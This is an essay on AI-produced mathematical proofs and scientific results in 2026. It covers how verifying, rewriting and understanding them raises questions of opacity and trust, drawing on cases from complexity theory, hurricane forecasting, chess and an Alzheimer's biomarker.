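In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the theorem VP ≠ VNP less than four hours apart. The theorem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have many more products, but the determinant has a shortcut. Since the late 1970s, mathematicians had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

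The proofs show that it has none. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. For an n × n grid, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must be at least

exp(c (log n)^{4/3}) = n^{c (log n)^{1/3}},

where c is some positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the work eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true amount of work is still unknown.

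Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's proof has about 440,000 lines, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). No mathematician had read Anthropic's proof in full when it came out. That is no reason to doubt it, because the Lean versions, as the computer scientist Aaronson writes, certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

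Aaronson could not yet fully explain why the new proofs work. He could outline them as a step that compresses the computation, followed by diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. Complexity theorists know of "barriers", reasons why whole styles of argument fail on questions like this. Aaronson thought there was probably an explanation of how the proofs avoid a version of one barrier, but he did not know how to give it.

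That story matters to anyone who wants to use the method on another problem, most obviously P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The new theorem raised Aaronson's confidence that the answer is no only from 95% to 96%. A researcher needs to understand the proof to judge whether the same argument will work for P versus NP, because she can infer little about that from the fact that VP ≠ VNP.

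*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October, some with Lean proofs, and that people had understood almost none of them. One result settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper on this result "impossible" to read without AI help. She asked a model for two of the central claims, and it assembled them from statements scattered throughout the paper.

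Moshkovitz's case is one of the better uses of a model's explanation, because she wanted to know why the theorem is true, not how the model found the proof, and she could compare the explanation with the paper.

### Whether the theorem is the one announced

The gap between a formal theorem and its title caused difficulty with another result. Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced an AI proof in October 2026 and gave it to five outside experts, led by the physicist David Gross. The experts withheld it from publication while they checked it.

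The committee's main task was to compare definitions. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof matched the informal account. Douglas and colleagues later reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its result was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

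The theory exists, but the computer check alone had not established that. The experts had to understand the statement of the theorem, which usually takes far less work than understanding the proof but still requires knowledge of the subject. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Lean can't detect that either, because missing references don't affect whether a proof is valid.

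Many differences between a Lean file and the written paper are harmless, and Aaronson is understandably impatient with people who treat any difference as grounds to declare a proof false. But the Yang–Mills case shows that some differences matter, and that experts can find and fix them.

### Rewriting proofs for people

Mathematicians have begun to turn AI proofs into papers that others can follow. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof about the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many results in computer science depended on the assumption that nobody could lower the exponent. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof, and published it in October 2026 as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. The published proof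 lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992.

The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n^{0.0008} is about 1.017, so the new method would save less than 2% of the work even if each step took no longer than before. The result matters because it disproves a widely used assumption. Researchers who built on that assumption need to see where it fails, and a proof that only a computer can follow would not help them much.

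Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did similar work on the problem of connecting all the points of a network with the lowest total weight of links. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the treatment of the problem, then simplified and clarified it. OpenAI has also assigned outside experts to some of its largest results. According to 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the experts' tasks include understanding the proofs, writing readable accounts of them and checking what they draw from earlier work.

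A rewritten proof doesn't have to be faithful to the model's own search, because a reader can check every line, but it may lose the account of what the model tried. In a talk reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Terence Tao said that describing what worked and what didn't helps people care about a result, and that current AI tools are "very opaque about their process". He added that mathematicians had not emphasised the process in the past either. A polished human paper also leaves out the dead ends, but its author can usually describe them to a colleague who asks. If a model describes its dead ends, the description may not match what it did, as with any self-explanation.

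### The medallists' declaration

Tao also published a declaration in September 2026 with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

The argument is that for a long time nobody could solve a famous mathematical problem without new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that understanding had improved. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a company can produce solutions quickly and move on, a solution no longer shows that anyone's understanding has improved. The medallists fear that mass production of "true/false" statements will crowd out the slow work of discussing and simplifying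 proofs.

The most searching reply came from Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that people learn from attempting problems. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by subtracting neighbouring cubes:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences of those: 12, 18, 24
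- and again: 6, 6

He noticed that this always ends in a constant, which is n! for nth powers. The observation did not lead to a proof, but he understood the topic much better when he met it again in class.

Gowers objects to how the medallists rank understanding and problem solving. He sees a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand things and those who value understanding because it helps them solve problems. He doesn't want to tell people at the problem-solving end, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

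This is a good answer to the claim that mathematics has one primary goal, since someone who mainly wants to know whether VP equals VNP now knows. It is a weaker answer to the medallists' practical worry, because even a committed problem-solver needs understanding to solve problems. If models solve the next problem too, she may need less understanding, but she would no longer be solving the problem herself.

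Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that understanding has always been selective, since mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand. Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are too long for any individual to fully understand. That is true, and it supports using machine-checked theorems as tools. But when mathematicians use a human theorem, someone usually understands each part of the proof and can say whether it extends to a new case. For many of the October results, nobody could do that yet.

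In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but blames mathematicians' own institutions, which have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. The mathematician Daniel Litt is more hopeful. In *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he imagines a machine that answers the most important questions and writes beautiful explanations. This would not in itself produce human understanding, so he expects mathematicians to be needed more, if universities start to reward them for understanding and teaching.

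### Forecasters and a model with a record

Forecasters can soon check a weather forecast against the actual weather, although no computer can certify it in advance. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used AI models since June 2025. The physical models they had long relied on divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from past weather and storms instead, and it has no equations that a meteorologist could read as a theory of hurricanes.

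The model's record is very good. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks it among its best tools. The extra day can decide whether a city has time to evacuate. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. The comparison covers only part of one season, but the model also did very well in 2025.

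Forecasters use the DeepMind model alongside the physical models and decide how much weight to give each. The Guardian described an example from October 2025, when Hurricane Melissa was approaching Jamaica. About 40 of the DeepMind model's 50 simulations had the storm reaching Category 5, the highest category. The forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, predicted unusually fast strengthening to Category 4, and wrote that he was not ready to forecast Category 5 because the storm's path was uncertain. Melissa did reach Category 5, as most of the simulations had predicted, but one storm isn't enough to show that Papin's caution was a mistake. A forecaster who always followed the most extreme simulation would often raise false alarms.

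In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosopher Juan Durán and his coauthor Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing a computer's results without being able to follow the computation, as long as a reliable process produced them. They call this view computational reliabilism. The evidence for reliability includes software tests, checks that results stay stable when assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment, all of which a hurricane model can have.

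However, a process is reliable only for some range of cases, and an average error barely reflects performance on rare ones. Suppose one storm in 50 is unlike any before it, and the model's error on that storm is 200 kilometres instead of the usual 100. The average over all 50 storms rises only to 102 kilometres, so a model could have the lowest average error and still fail badly on the storm that matters most.

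Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) created such a case on purpose in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data without any storms of Category 3 to 5, then tested it on Category 5 storms. It predicted storms that were too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model forecast Category 5 storms there better, evidently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. These results show that good forecasts of ordinary storms are not enough to establish how a model would handle a record-breaking one, though they come from a different model and so don't show how DeepMind's would perform.

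Physical models have an advantage in forecasting unprecedented storms, because the laws of motion and heat still hold in them. But these models can't compute every cloud, so they use approximations that scientists have tuned to past weather, and those may also fail. When an AI model and a physical model give different forecasts for such a storm, a forecaster can at least examine the physical model's assumptions one by one, but she has no similar way to find out why the AI model's forecast differs.

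### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

For decades, chess players have had computers they can't beat, and they can check a move by letting a strong program play on from it. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

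The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They took positions in which its search clearly preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a direction v in the activations that separated the two:

v · h(preferred line) ≥ v · h(rejected line).

Here h is the activation at a given point in the line. The method favours directions that use few of the activation's numbers. Each direction is a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's preferred lines have more of.

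Many candidate concepts would be useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games, which suggests that people didn't already know them. They also tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions.

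Finally, four leading grandmasters each solved puzzles based on the concepts without help, studied AlphaZero's lines of play for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

All four players improved after studying AlphaZero's lines, but this is encouraging rather than strong evidence because the group was so small and there was no comparison group. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would have improved about 6% of the time, or (½)⁴. They may also have improved just because they got used to this kind of puzzle. A second group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would have helped separate these possibilities. The experiment also doesn't show that the players won more games afterwards.

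The study's design is still better than that of most studies of explanation. The grandmasters had to use what they had learned in positions they had not seen, rather than rate how helpful the lessons felt. This is close to what an observer does in a simulatability test. AlphaZero also plays far better than any person, so people who learn to predict its moves learn better moves.

### A biomarker read from a model

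In one biological case, researchers went further and tested a pattern from a model on new patients. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a model called Pleiades on such fragments and used it to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from those without it. In January 2026, Prima Mente and the interpretability company Goodfire reported that the model's predictions relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had studied in cancer but not as a sign of Alzheimer's.

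The researchers then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths and tested it on a separate group of patients, where the pattern also held. This makes it less likely that the model had picked up a peculiarity of the first group, such as the heading "Cardiology clinic" in the doctor's notes.

The test result doesn't depend on whether the researchers explained Pleiades correctly. Even if they had misread the model and fragment length had played no part in its predictions, the simple classifier would have worked just as well on the new patients. An unfaithful explanation can therefore still lead to a discovery, as long as someone tests the claim about the world separately.

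The result still calls for caution, partly because both companies have a commercial interest in it. Fragment lengths also depend on how quickly a laboratory processes the blood, because white blood cells that break down in the tube release long pieces of DNA. If clinics handled patients' samples differently from healthy people's in both groups, the same pattern could appear in each without having anything to do with the disease. To link the pattern to the disease, researchers would need samples that were all handled the same way and, eventually, a biological reason for the difference.

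### When opacity matters

Eamon Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains why cases like these can succeed. Duede distinguishes between finding a hypothesis and justifying it. If scientists treat a network's output as a suggestion and then support it by other means, they don't need to know how the network works. Not knowing is a problem only when the output itself is supposed to justify the hypothesis.

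One of his examples comes from knot theory. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with mathematicians, trained a network to predict one property of a knot from its geometric measurements. An input attribution suggested that three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians guessed a formula linking them to the property, found counterexamples, corrected the formula and proved the new version. Attributions can mislead, as the impossibility theorems show, but a misleading one would only have wasted some of the mathematicians' time.

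Under Duede's distinction, the model's opacity doesn't weaken the proof of VP ≠ VNP, because the Lean proof justifies the theorem without any appeal to the model. Opacity does matter in hurricane forecasting, where a forecaster can't wait for independent confirmation before issuing a warning. The model's output is therefore part of her justification, and she has to rely on something like Durán's argument from reliability.

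In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that how much scientists can learn from a model is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent, rather than by the model's complexity. She compares a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from pictures of their faces. The first can add to doctors' understanding because they have long known that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancer. There was no comparable evidence for the theory behind the second, and its accuracy might come from grooming or from how people pose.

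For the Alzheimer's result, this means that a perfect account of Pleiades would not be enough. Scientists also need evidence that fragment length is linked to the disease. But Sullivan may underestimate the value of looking inside the model. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), that scientists can't explain a phenomenon with a model they don't sufficiently understand. In this case, at least, nobody would have known to look for a link with fragment length if the researchers had not asked what the model was using.

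Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett fear that AI will lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) describes three ways scientists may think they understand something when they don't. They may overestimate their understanding of a phenomenon because a model predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also believe that a tool is free of any standpoint, although it reflects its training data and the people who made it.

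Their argument draws on research about how people overestimate their own knowledge, not on measurements of scientists who use AI, so it can't establish how common these illusions are in laboratories. The first illusion is plausible, because in experiments where volunteers read GPT-4's explanations, their confidence in predicting the model rose far more than their accuracy did. Mathematicians who read a fluent AI summary of the VP ≠ VNP proof could also overestimate their understanding, so asking them whether they understood it wouldn't establish whether they did. A better test, like the one the grandmasters took, would give them a related problem that the summary doesn't mention and check whether they can tell if the method works there.
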